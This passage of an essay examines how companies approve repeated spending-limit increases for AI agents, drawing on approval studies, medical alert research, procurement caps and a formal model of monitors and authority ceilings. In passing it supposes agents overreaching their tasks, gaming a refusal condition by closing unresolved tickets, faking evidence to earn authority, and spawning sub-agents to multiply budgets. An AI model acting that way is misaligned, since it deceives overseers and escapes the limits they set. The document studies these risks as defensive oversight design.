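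Even when approvers decide each request separately, they may miss a bad one among good ones. Backmann and colleagues point out that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and that a long run of healthy cases may lower a radiologist's expectation of finding cancer in the next. A request's position in the batch may also matter. With Turan's curve and C = 25, an approver would catch every bad request at the top of a batch of fifty but only half of those at the bottom, and would catch all of them in two batches of 25. Real declines are probably smaller. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that, in a large English trial, changing the order in which radiologists examined cases to counter fatigue made no difference in short sessions. Sorting a batch so that the largest cumulative multiples come first is still worthwhile, because it takes no extra work and approvers are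 likely to be most attentive when they make the most consequential decisions.

Batching also makes agents wait, for three and a half days on average and up to seven if the batch is weekly. The agent in the running example would run out of money half a day after filing its twelfth request. Filing earlier solves most of this problem, as it does for cooldowns. A daily batch is a reasonable compromise for an approver who gets two or three requests a day, though it saves few interruptions at that volume.

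### Fewer prompts, weaker protection

A company can also reduce requests by letting people decide some in advance with standing rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

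One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model automatically allowed eight actions and left the other ten, including all those that overreached, for people to decide. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
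|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but people with rules blocked 20.1 points less overreach than people who reviewed every action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1, after adjustment). The rules did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. All three groups completed nearly all the necessary actions.

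Careless "allow" rules account for little of the difference. Of the 140 rules people wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which leave the decision until the prompt appears. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at the prompt. People with rules were more likely to approve each of the seven actions than people in the other two groups. For the lounge pass, 61 percent of them said yes, compared with 32 percent of those who were asked to approve every action.

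Some of that gap could arise because people who had written "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. This can't explain the whole gap, because even when the count includes everything the "never" rules blocked, 60 percent of overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40 percent under approval of every action. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already taken care of safety. Yan's data can't confirm this, although participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

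The study was not fully randomized, because Yan added more people to the rules group after the randomized recruitment had ended, but the result was similar, at 25.0 points, among those recruited at random. The day was also fictional, nobody could lose money, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much. Over months of real use, approval of every action might get worse while rules held steady. The experiment does show that people don't necessarily use the attention they save on some prompts to examine the others more closely. A request cap could have the same problem, because an approver who gets 25 requests instead of 50 may finish in half the time.

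People might be more willing to decide in advance if the rules were narrower. Yan's categories were so broad that "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a system that offers specific permissions when a prompt appears, such as permission to search only within one project folder. In a study, 16 people gave lasting permissions of this kind 3.5 times as often as they gave blanket permissions in a conventional interface. This shows that they were willing to decide in advance, but it doesn't show whether their decisions were good.

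A narrow rule for an agent's limit could be "raise this support agent to at most $1,500 a month until 30 June, and refuse anything above that". Unlike "ask me each time", this rule removes the small requests that a tired approver might otherwise approve without checking before the end of June.

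## Requiring the approver to write a reason

On a form such as nOps's, the requester uses the reason box to explain why more money would be useful. That text doesn't explain why the person responsible for the money agreed to the increase.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have independently arrived at designs in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded human decision. That record need not include a reason, and could consist of only a name, a time and the word "approved".

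### Thought, exposure and effort

Requiring a written reason might make the approver think, expose the decision to later readers, or simply make approval more work. The best form for the requirement is different in each case.

If writing a reason helps by making the approver think, the screen should ask pointed questions before the decision, and nobody would need to read the answers. If it helps because colleagues will see the reason, one signed sentence could be enough. If it helps because it takes effort, the content doesn't matter. Typing the agent's name thirty times would work as well as an explanation, and a company would want to require it only for the approvals it most wanted to discourage.

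### A trial with antibiotics

The best evidence on written reasons comes from medicine. Clinicians often prescribe antibiotics for colds, which are caused by viruses that antibiotics don't treat. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to reduce this prescribing in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. The study covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one or more of the three methods, or to none, for 18 months. All the clinicians received education about the prescribing guidelines.

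One remedy was to ask clinicians for a written justification when they ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis such as a cold, acute bronchitis or flu. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), describes an alert that summarised the guideline and asked any clinician who still wanted to prescribe to type a reason, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. The reason went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If a clinician left the box empty, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the order avoided both the typing and the entry.

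The rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent in the justification group and from 24.1 to 13.1 percent in the control group, so the justification accounts for 7.0 percentage points of the drop (95 percent interval 2.9 to 9.1). A company that introduced such a form and compared only the rates before and after would have attributed the whole 18-point drop to the form.

Another group of clinicians got a list of alternative treatments, such as medicines for the symptoms, when they entered the diagnosis. The list did not do significantly better than the control. It also interrupted clinicians and reminded them of other options, but it didn't require them to justify a prescription. If an interruption and a reminder were enough, the list should have worked about as well as the justification alert. The comparison isn't perfect, because the justification alert also stated that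 the guideline advised against antibiotics. A result short of significance also doesn't prove that the list had no effect.

The third remedy was a regular email comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of the best performers. Clinicians outside the top tenth received the subject line "You are not a top performer" and were told that they prescribed too many unnecessary antibiotics. Inappropriate prescribing fell significantly more in this group than in the control, although these clinicians wrote nothing and had no extra work when prescribing. This makes it more likely that the justification box worked by exposing clinicians' reasons to others than by adding effort. *A systematic review of theoretical constructs in CDS literature*, which covers software that advises clinicians, points out that the box combined the two, so the evidence is not conclusive. Separating them would require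 a group of clinicians who write reasons that nobody else can read.

An earlier and smaller trial of the same three remedies, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that none of them significantly affected prescribing for these diagnoses. Prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent across all participants, which left little room for one group to do better than another. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review that compares the two trials, gives the smaller trial's odds ratio as 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29, which is too wide to count against the larger trial.

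### What happened when the prompts stopped

Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, checked the same practices a year after the trial had ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

| Group | When the remedies ended | A year later |
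|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, and only the peer-comparison group was still significantly better than the control. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may quickly have noticed that the prompts were gone, whereas the peer-comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. They advise institutions to keep such measures in place long term. An approver who has written good reasons for a year may therefore lose the habit if the form stops requiring them.

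The clinicians also saw these prompts rarely. In the follow-up year, the practices recorded 7,489 visits for the relevant diagnoses, or about 30 per clinician if all 248 were still taking part. At the original prescribing rate of 23 percent, each clinician would have seen the justification alert about seven times a year. An approver with 600 limit requests a year would see a reason box more than eighty times as often.

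### What people type when the box appears too often

When hospital software produces many alerts, physicians can end up overriding most of them, even if each override takes an extra step. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million drug alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Physicians overrode 95 percent of them, each time having to pick an entry from a menu. They could then type an explanation.

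In 38 percent of overrides, users picked the entry that meant no reason. In another 43 percent they picked "physician approved override", which records only that the override happened. They typed something in fewer than one case in 200, and 68 percent of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Most of the decisions behind these entries were still sound. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79 percent appropriate. Many alerts were pointless. For example, a physician who combined warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose could trigger several duplicate-drug warnings. But for one type of allergy alert, the pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. They had to open the patients' records to tell the good overrides from the bad, because the recorded reasons were mostly no help.

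A more informative menu doesn't solve this. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden warnings about drug interactions in primary care, the most common choice was "will monitor as recommended", at 44 percent. That option gives a reason, but it is a promise providers can make with one click. Providers chose "other" 98 times and gave an explanation in 18 of those cases. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate.

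Some typed reasons are useful to the designer. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure in kidney patients that fired only 1,243 times. Clinicians typed 98 comments, saying that a patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, that they disagreed with the alert, or that they were leaving the matter to another physician. The designer can learn from the first two kinds where the alert is wrong. Like the clinicians who left the matter to someone else, an approver of a limit request might write only that a colleague agreed to it a few months ago.

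### Readers who improve a decision, and readers who don't

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when it reduces errors of judgment, has no effect on them or makes them worse. It helps most when people learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know. They then try to anticipate objections. If they know what the reader wants to hear, it is easier to write that, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did. A researcher quoted in The Atlantic said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

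A reason written for a manager who plainly wants the agent to keep running is therefore probably of little use. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability could lead advertising agency staff to stress what their colleagues would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. A better reader for the reason would be someone from another department, picked at random each quarter, and the approver should know about that reader before opening the request.

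An approver's commitment to earlier decisions is a harder problem. In the running example, Ortiz has approved nine of the eleven earlier increases. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite research in which accountability made people more defensive and more inclined to stick with a failing investment. If Ortiz has to justify the twelfth increase, the easiest reason to write is a defence of the first eleven. The reason for the twelfth should therefore come from someone who approved none of the earlier increases.

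Tetlock and Mellers also distinguish better judgment from a changed threshold. Two analysts may be equally good at telling real threats from false ones, yet one raises the alarm much more readily. Pressure to justify decisions may change how readily an analyst raises the alarm without improving accuracy. The antibiotic trial can't rule this out for written reasons, because it counted prescriptions that guidelines advised against, so a general reluctance to prescribe would also have counted as success. Most limit requests are probably reasonable, so a form that only made approvers more reluctant would mainly block good increases.

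A company can judge an approver by how they reached a decision or by how it turned out. Judging by outcomes is unfair when nobody could have foreseen them. Judging the process may achieve nothing, or it can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, reports that having to justify the process changed neither how accurate people's judgments were nor which strategies they used.

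### A form for the twelfth request

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested approvers who write reasons for granting an AI agent's requests. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studied a different task, in which people were prompted to examine an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Yan's participants wrote rules rather than reasons, and they approved more overreach than people who had written nothing, so writing does not by itself protect against overreach. The form below is therefore inferred from the medical trial and the accountability research.

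The software already has the dates, amounts and cumulative multiple, so the approver should write only what the software can't supply. Three questions cover most of that: what has changed since the last increase, what the agent achieved with that increase, and what would justify refusing the next one. Here are two sets of answers to the request of 24 November, which would raise the limit from $7,430 to $8,916 (the details are invented).

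| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What has changed since the last increase? | Usage is up and the agent is close to its limit. | We opened Spanish-language support on 3 November. Tickets resolved per day rose from 104 to 125. |
| What did the agent achieve with it? | Performing well, team is happy. | 3,000 tickets by the 24th, against 2,500 by 24 October, at $2.43 each in both months. Customers reopened 4% both times. |
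| What would justify refusal next time? | If there are problems. | A cost above $2.75 per ticket, or more than 6% reopened. |

The weak answers would fit any of the twelve requests, even if they are all true. A later reader could check every figure in the strong answers and might find that Spanish-language support opened in September.

The third question is the most useful because the approver answers it before anyone is waiting for the next request to be approved. When the agent asks for $10,699 in December, the screen can show the approver's condition beside the latest figures. If tickets now cost $2.90 each, the approver has to refuse or explain what has changed. An approver can get around this by setting a condition the agent will never breach, such as $10 per ticket. The agent might also learn to meet the condition without doing the work, for example by closing tickets it hasn't resolved.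 The strong answer includes reopened tickets for this reason.

Before showing the requested limit, the software could also ask the approver what limit the agent needs, to encourage independent thought. *AI Watchdog* describes this technique, in which people commit to a judgment before they see a recommendation, as more reliable than explanations for one-off decisions. It seems to help people less if they don't enjoy thinking hard, and it may also help tired approvers less.

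An approver should be able to leave the form blank. A minimum length would only lead approvers to type longer filler than "CCCC". It would be better to copy the antibiotic trial and record a blank as "No reason was given for this increase" in the agent's history, with the approver's name. The physicians in Riyadh left many blanks, but nothing suggests that their colleagues saw them.

### How often to ask, and for which answer

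Requiring three written answers for every request would be a mistake. At five minutes per request, 600 requests a year would take 50 hours, and the answers would soon resemble the ones from Riyadh.

One option is to ask for a reason only when an increase takes the limit past another doubling of the original baseline. If each increase is 20 percent, the limit passes 2, 4 and 8 times the baseline at the fourth, eighth and twelfth approvals. Approvers for fifty such agents would then write 150 reasons a year instead of 600, reducing the writing time to 12.5 hours. They would still have to give reasons far more often than the clinicians had to justify prescriptions, but the prompt would similarly mark the approval as out of the ordinary.

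Requiring a reason only for refusals makes approval the easier choice. Companies may be tempted to do this because the person who is refused will want to know why. Persell and colleagues designed their alert on the principle that people tend to choose the option that needs no special action. That option takes less effort and looks like the recommended choice, and people regret a bad result more when they actively chose it. In the trial, the easy option was not prescribing, which the designers wanted to encourage. Requiring an explanation only for "no" would push approvers towards higher limits in the same way.

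If only approvals require a written reason, an approver could refuse a good request just to avoid writing. For routine requests, approving and refusing should each take one click. When an increase takes the limit past another doubling, both should require a few sentences of explanation, and an approver who refuses should also tell the requester what evidence would change the decision.

### Copied and machine-written reasons

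Displaying the previous reason beside the new one makes repetition obvious to anyone who reads the record. This is more useful than blocking text pasted from last month, which software can easily detect, because people would just change a word. A company could also remove the names and amounts from ten reasons and ask a colleague to match them to their requests. If the colleague can't do better than chance, the reasons contain almost nothing specific.

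AI-drafted reasons are harder to deal with because they can be fluent, specific and different every time. If an approver pastes in a summary like the ones nOps generates, the same model may have written both the case for the increase and the human's recorded reason for approving it.

Peer review of scientific papers gives an idea of how approvers might respond to this requirement, since reviewers also have to write reasons for a verdict. About 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, an AI conference, were almost entirely machine-written, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), even though reviewers risked their reputations by submitting them. The machine-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for human ones, and praised and criticised different things. Differences between the papers don't seem to explain such gaps. In an analysis of earlier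 ICLR reviews, cited in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 higher than other reviews of the same paper and raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percent.

Models can lean towards approval or rejection. *Gen-Review* (2025) found that machine-written reviews favour a positive outcome, but *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found the reverse for metareviews, which weigh up the individual reviews and recommend a decision. A model recommended accepting 44 of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 107. An approver who asks a model to draft a reason may adopt the model's verdict along with its wording, and can't assume that the verdict errs in a particular direction.

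Reading an AI's reasons carefully might be a safeguard, but the evidence is mixed. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports an experiment with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that an AI's explanations can lead people to worse decisions than its recommendations alone. By contrast, ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers who could see an algorithm's rationale overrode it more selectively and with better results, because they noticed when the rationale contradicted itself. Five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, may reconcile these results, since they found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. An approver can easily check "Tickets cost $2.43 each" if the figure links to the log,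 but "The agent delivers strong value" is hard to check.

A safer use of AI is to let the approver write first and have a model comment on the draft. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* describes a randomized experiment at ICLR that offered such feedback on 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received it, 27 percent revised their reviews. The revised reviews were 80 words longer, and readers judged them more informative. A model could point out that the weak answers above contain no figures and would have fitted any earlier request. The approver would still have to find out what the agent had done with the money.

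## Step limits and hard ceilings

An approver can write an honest, careful reason for each of twelve increases and still end up with a limit 8.9 times the original. A step limit restricts how much one approval can add, and a hard ceiling restricts the total.

### Why a step limit needs a ceiling

If each approval can add at most a fraction s of the current limit, then after n approvals an original limit of L₀ can have reached

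L₀ × (1 + s)^n

This has no upper bound, because n can keep growing. With a hard ceiling of M times the original baseline, the most it can reach is

L₀ × min(M, (1 + s)^n)

The table gives the highest cumulative multiple under three rules. All three use steps of 20 percent, and the last column adds a ceiling of three times the baseline.

| Approvals | Step is 20% of current limit | Step is 20% of original baseline | Step is 20% of current limit, ceiling of 3 |
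|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.99 | 2.2 | 2.99 |
| 7 | 3.58 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 8.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 79.5 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

In the running example, six approvals raise the limit from $1,000 to $2,986 a month. Because the ceiling is $3,000, the software cuts the seventh increase to $14, and the ordinary approver can't grant an eighth.

The ceiling saves much more in the second year than in the first. Suppose the agent receives an increase every month and spends everything its limit allows. Without the ceiling, it can spend about $39,600 in its first twelve months and $353,000 in the next twelve. With the ceiling, it can spend about $27,900 and then $36,000.

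A step limit is still useful below the ceiling. If an approver types $12,000 instead of $1,200, the ceiling alone would let the limit rise to $3,000, while a 20 percent step limit would hold it at $1,200. But getting from the baseline to the ceiling takes 23 approvals at 5 percent a step, compared with 3 at 50 percent. Since the ceiling bounds the total increase, a company can allow fairly large steps so that approvers handle fewer requests.

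Measuring each 20 percent step against the original baseline makes growth linear, so twelve approvals raise the limit to 3.4 times the baseline instead of 8.9 times. Reaching ten times the baseline then takes 45 approvals rather than 13, but it is still possible. The steps also become too small for an agent whose work is growing quickly. At 3.2 times the baseline, a 20 percent increase in work would require four approvals.

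### Two ways to cap contract changes

Public purchasing raises a similar problem. An authority could award a small contract after a competition and then enlarge it repeatedly without letting other companies bid. Article 72 of the EU's Directive 2014/24 lists the changes an authority can make without a new competition.

Some of these changes need a particular justification, such as extra work that the authority can't practically give to another contractor, or a change in circumstances that a diligent authority could not have foreseen. In both cases, the price can rise by up to 50 percent of the original contract's value, but that cap applies to each change separately. Five increases of €400,000 could therefore take a €1 million contract to €3 million while staying within the cap.

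Smaller changes don't need such a justification, but the directive caps their total. The net value of successive changes must stay below 10 percent of the initial contract value for services and supplies, or 15 percent for construction works, and also below a fixed monetary threshold. On a €1 million service contract, two increases of €40,000 would pass, but a third would not unless the authority had cut something else in the meantime.

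For the larger changes, the directive's safeguards are the justification, a public notice and a ban on consecutive changes "aimed at circumventing" it. That ban would do little to stop ratcheting, because an approver who grants 20 percent every month usually isn't trying to get around anything. A cumulative cap works whatever the approver intended. These rules may not last, since the European Commission proposed in September 2026 to replace the directive with a regulation, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*.

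### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a formal model in which an agent with a good record can earn more authority, but only up to a boundary that stays the same however good its record is.

In the model, a user who authorizes an agent fixes a ceiling B, the set of effects the agent can ever have under that grant, such as changing files in one folder. The user also fixes a starting set of permissions within B. The software can later propose a different set. A monitor outside the agent's control then activates only the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling:

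active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. For numbers, such as a count of permitted actions, the overlap is the smaller value, so a proposed limit of $3,583 under a $3,000 ceiling becomes $3,000. The monitor always accepts a proposal to reduce authority, but accepts an expansion only with evidence of a kind the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

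Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can extend its effects beyond the ceilings that users have issued. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The monitor checks every protected effect, meaning every effect that the permissions are supposed to control.
- The monitor's description of a requested action covers everything the action will actually do.
- All active authority, including any that an agent passes to a sub-agent, lies within a ceiling issued by a user.
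- The agent can't control the monitor.

The proof links these together:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The first containment is the second assumption. The next holds because the monitor admits an action only if its requested effects lie within the active authority, and the last is the third assumption. An admitted action therefore can't have an effect outside the ceiling. Because the monitor checks every protected effect, all protected effects stay within the ceiling.

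The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs, and real spending controls don't always satisfy those assumptions. For money, the first assumption would be that the actual cost never exceeds the estimate the software checked. OpenAI's controller ensures this by setting aside the highest possible price before each call. Paperclip checks after a run, which is how its example agent spent $53 under a $50 cap. A spending ceiling also needs a running total, because the theorem covers each effect separately. A thousand payments of $50 would all comply with a rule that permits $50 payments. The model handles budgets as a separate check.

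For the same reason, an agent's own evidence can't be allowed to move the ceiling. An agent may be able to influence the test results, error rates and task histories that count in its favour. If it fakes all of them, its active authority can rise only to B, which the user accepted at the start. If good results could also raise B, the only limit would be how high the agent could push it through its own conduct. Evidence from the agent can help decide whether it gets $1,200 or $3,000 a month, but not whether the ceiling becomes $9,000. This is also a reason to put a ceiling on any scheme that widens an agent's authority after a run of approvals, such as the one Jarmak criticises.

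An owner who wants to guarantee anything tighter than the ceiling has to require something the agent can't produce itself. Zhang and Zhang suggest an outside attestation, a calendar date, a human signature or an evaluation that the agent can't run on itself. The signature is the weakest of these when the approver is tired. If an approver grants nearly every request, the agent can get a signature just by asking, so the owner should assume the limit will reach the ceiling.

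Even an honest agent's authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because old evidence remains valid and nothing forces a reduction. Zhang and Zhang recommend removing permissions that the agent has not used for a set number of steps. This lowers the usual exposure but not the worst case, because the agent can earn the permissions back the same way. An owner should therefore choose a ceiling they would accept the agent reaching every month, rather than one they expect it never to reach. Zhang and Zhang's paper has no data on how often real agents outgrow their grants or how much work it would take to check.

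### A ceiling for each agent and one for all of them

Cloudflare sells a gateway that passes a company's requests on to AI models. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* explains that the gateway adds up the cost of these requests and, once spending reaches a set limit, blocks further ones until the period resets. The company can instead have the gateway switch to a cheaper model. Because the gateway records a request's cost only after the request completes, a burst of requests can exceed the limit. If $1 is left and an agent sends 100 requests at once, each costing 50 cents, it could overspend by $49.

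Companies can change these limits through a dashboard or a programming interface, so a limit is a hard ceiling only if neither the agent nor the ordinary approver has access to those settings.

A company can give every agent a separate budget by attaching a label, such as the agent's ID, to each request, but this doesn't limit the company's total spending. Fifty agents with monthly ceilings of $3,000 each could spend $150,000 a month, and the number of agents can grow. The gateway opens a new budget for every new label, so an agent that starts nine sub-agents with their own labels has ten budgets to draw on. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires only that each effect fall within at least one ceiling.

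A second rule that ignores labels can cap all spending at, say, $80,000. The gateway checks every applicable rule before it forwards a request and blocks the request if any budget has run out. The company still needs the separate ceilings, because under the shared one alone a single faulty agent could spend the whole $80,000 and stop the other 49. Its own $3,000 ceiling limits it to less than 4 percent of the total, apart from any brief overshoot.

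A monthly ceiling also gives little protection against a fault that lasts one night. AWS therefore recommends separate limits for each reasoning cycle, task and day. If an agent has ceilings of $3,000 a month and $200 a day, a faulty loop could spend at most $200 before someone looks at it the next morning, provided the daily limit doesn't reset overnight.

### Who may raise the ceiling

A ceiling that nobody can raise will eventually stop work that the company wants. But a ceiling that triples on request is only a larger step limit, since one increase takes it from 3 to 9 times the original limit and a second takes it to 27. In the running example, ceilings of 3, 9 and 27 would interrupt the seventh, thirteenth and nineteenth monthly increases. The person in charge of the ceiling would decide about twice a year for each agent, or 100 times a year for fifty agents, which leaves more time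 for each decision than an ordinary approver has with 600 requests a year.

That person should not be the one who approved the earlier increases. In a study of a working organization, Dunegan found conditional support for the idea that people are less likely to persist with a failing project if someone else made the original decision. Earlier evidence came mainly from students in controlled settings.

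Having a different person approve an increase is not always enough, as JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described them in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). In January 2012, one trading unit's positions pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much it might lose in a day. Chief executive Jamie Dimon approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Within days, the unit adopted a new model that halved the estimate of the unit's risk from $132 million to $66 million. The unit kept adding to its positions, which eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank abandoned the new model in May.

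The temporary increase came from someone senior to the traders and had an end date. A cautious designer might advise both safeguards, but neither helped once the new model made the same positions look half as risky. Changing how a company measures an agent's spending should therefore require the same permission as raising the agent's ceiling. Cloudflare's spending figures, for instance, are estimates based on token counts and prices, and its limits apply only to models whose prices it knows. Someone may be able to let an agent spend more without raising its ceiling, by editing a price list or moving the agent to an unpriced model.

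The subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and advisory levels between January and April 2012. Traders can exceed limits that often only if crossing one triggers a report instead of stopping them. In software for agents, such a limit would be an alert rather than a hard ceiling.

The US debt limit, which caps the Treasury's borrowing, is much better protected, because raising it requires an act of Congress. Congress has nevertheless raised, extended or redefined it at least 78 times since 1960, and in July 2025 it added $5 trillion, taking the limit to $41.1 trillion. Congress decides on spending and taxes in other laws, so by the time borrowing reaches the limit, refusing an increase would mean not paying bills that the government already owes. The limit hasn't permanently kept debt below any level, but it does give lawmakers a chance to bargain. The 2011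 increase, for example, came with caps on future spending.

A company can put itself in the same position if it dismisses its support staff because an agent handles all the tickets. When the agent reaches its ceiling, the company has little choice but to raise the ceiling. The review should happen while the company can still practically refuse. In the running example, a review that starts when the limit passes $2,000 would take place in March 2026, three months before the ceiling cuts the June increase.

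Requiring a second approver helps if that person examines the case independently, and a delay gives whoever pays the bill time to object. Neither ensures that anyone reconsiders the whole arrangement. Under Article 72, contract changes that fit none of the permitted cases require a new procurement procedure, which lets other companies compete for the work. The equivalent for an agent would be to ask whether the company would set up a $9,000-a-month agent for this job today, and whether a cheaper way exists.

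Such a review may also be necessary when nobody has asked for more money. In Zhang and Zhang's model, the user specifies which kinds of change leave a grant in force. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent stays under its ceiling. New tools, a different model or a new stage of the task could all suspend it. AWS similarly advises companies to review costs before upgrading an agent's model or adding expensive tools.

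### Do people keep to budgets set in advance?

Software can enforce a ceiling without relying on anyone's self-control, but whoever is allowed to raise it must still be willing to refuse an increase. Psychologists have studied a similar difficulty called "escalation of commitment", the tendency to keep investing in a losing project because of what one has already put into it.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to reduce escalation of commitment. One of the three most effective was to set a minimum target in advance and change course if the project missed it. This rule concerns results rather than spending, so it is closer to the approver's written condition for refusing the next increase than to a $3,000 ceiling. A company could attach such a condition to the ceiling too.

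The support for this is thin. *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, records one replication attempt, which failed. That attempt concerned accountability for the decision process or its outcome, so it doesn't show that preset targets fail, but the register has no successful replication of them either.

Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, examined budgets more directly. Heath proposed that people set a mental budget for a type of expense, track their spending against it and resist going over. A laboratory study with real money supported this. According to Fennema (2008), Heath's undergraduate participants sometimes stopped investing even when the future benefits exceeded the future costs. For someone deciding whether to raise an agent's ceiling, a budget could therefore prevent a wasteful increase or lead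 them to refuse a profitable one.

Lee, Keil and Kasi ran an experiment with 349 information technology professionals, reported in *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal on Software Project Escalation*, and found that very difficult and very specific budget and schedule goals could limit escalation. This favours an exact figure such as $3,000 over "about three times what we started with". It supports a very tight ceiling less strongly, because a budget that stops people from prolonging a bad project may also stop them from funding a good one.

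None of these studies involved people approving limits for AI agents. The participants made decisions about their own projects or imagined investments, and they could usually see whether the project was losing money. An approver may not know whether an agent's work is worth its cost.

### When the ceiling is too low or becomes a target

Whoever sets a ceiling at the start knows little about how useful the agent will become. The support agent in the running example resolves 3,000 tickets for $7,281, or about $2.43 each. With a $3,000 ceiling, it could resolve only about 1,230 a month, and the company would have to pay people to handle the rest or leave them unanswered. If people cost more than $2.43 a ticket and do no better work, the ceiling costs the company money.

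Consumers have the same difficulty with household budgets. Heath and Soll (1996), in *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions*, point out that people can't perfectly predict what they will want to buy, so they set aside too much for some categories and too little for others. Their three studies suggest that budgeting can make people consume less than would be best for them.

A company can avoid some of this by basing the ceiling on how much it is willing to risk before someone reviews the arrangement again, rather than on a guess about how much the agent will need in a year. The acceptable risk depends on the company's finances, which it knows better than the agent's future workload. The ceiling will still sometimes interrupt good work, but the harm can be small if a review takes days rather than months. Switching to a cheaper model, as Cloudflare allows, can keep part of the work going.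 AWS recommends slowing an agent as it nears its daily budget and reserving abrupt stops for runaway sessions.

A ceiling can also encourage spending. In experiments described by Brigham Young University, shoppers who first thought about a target price, a maximum price or a budget for one purchase, such as a television or a mattress, then preferred higher-quality, more expensive items. An approver who sees "$3,000 maximum" beside a request for $2,500 may likewise find the request modest. The effect could be weaker for approvers because, unlike shoppers, they may gain nothing from a higher limit. It is still better to display the original $1,000 limit prominently and leave out how much room remains below the ceiling.

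The researchers distinguish budgets for single purchases from aggregate budgets, which they say still work. For agents, the nearest equivalent to an aggregate budget is the $80,000 shared ceiling, which also protects the company if individual ceilings become targets. Fifty agents that all reach $3,000 would cost $150,000 a month, so a company that can't pay this has to decide which agents get less.

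## Combining the devices and testing whether approval works

A company that uses all of these devices has to decide what order to apply them in. An approver shouldn't spend five minutes on a request that the ceiling rules out, and checking the amount is useless if the approver can change it afterwards.

### One request through every check

The procedure below uses the $1,000 baseline from the running example, with a ceiling of $3,000, at least 30 days between increases, and a maximum of 20 percent per increase.

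1. Software compares the requested limit with the ceiling and sends anything higher to the person in charge of the ceiling.
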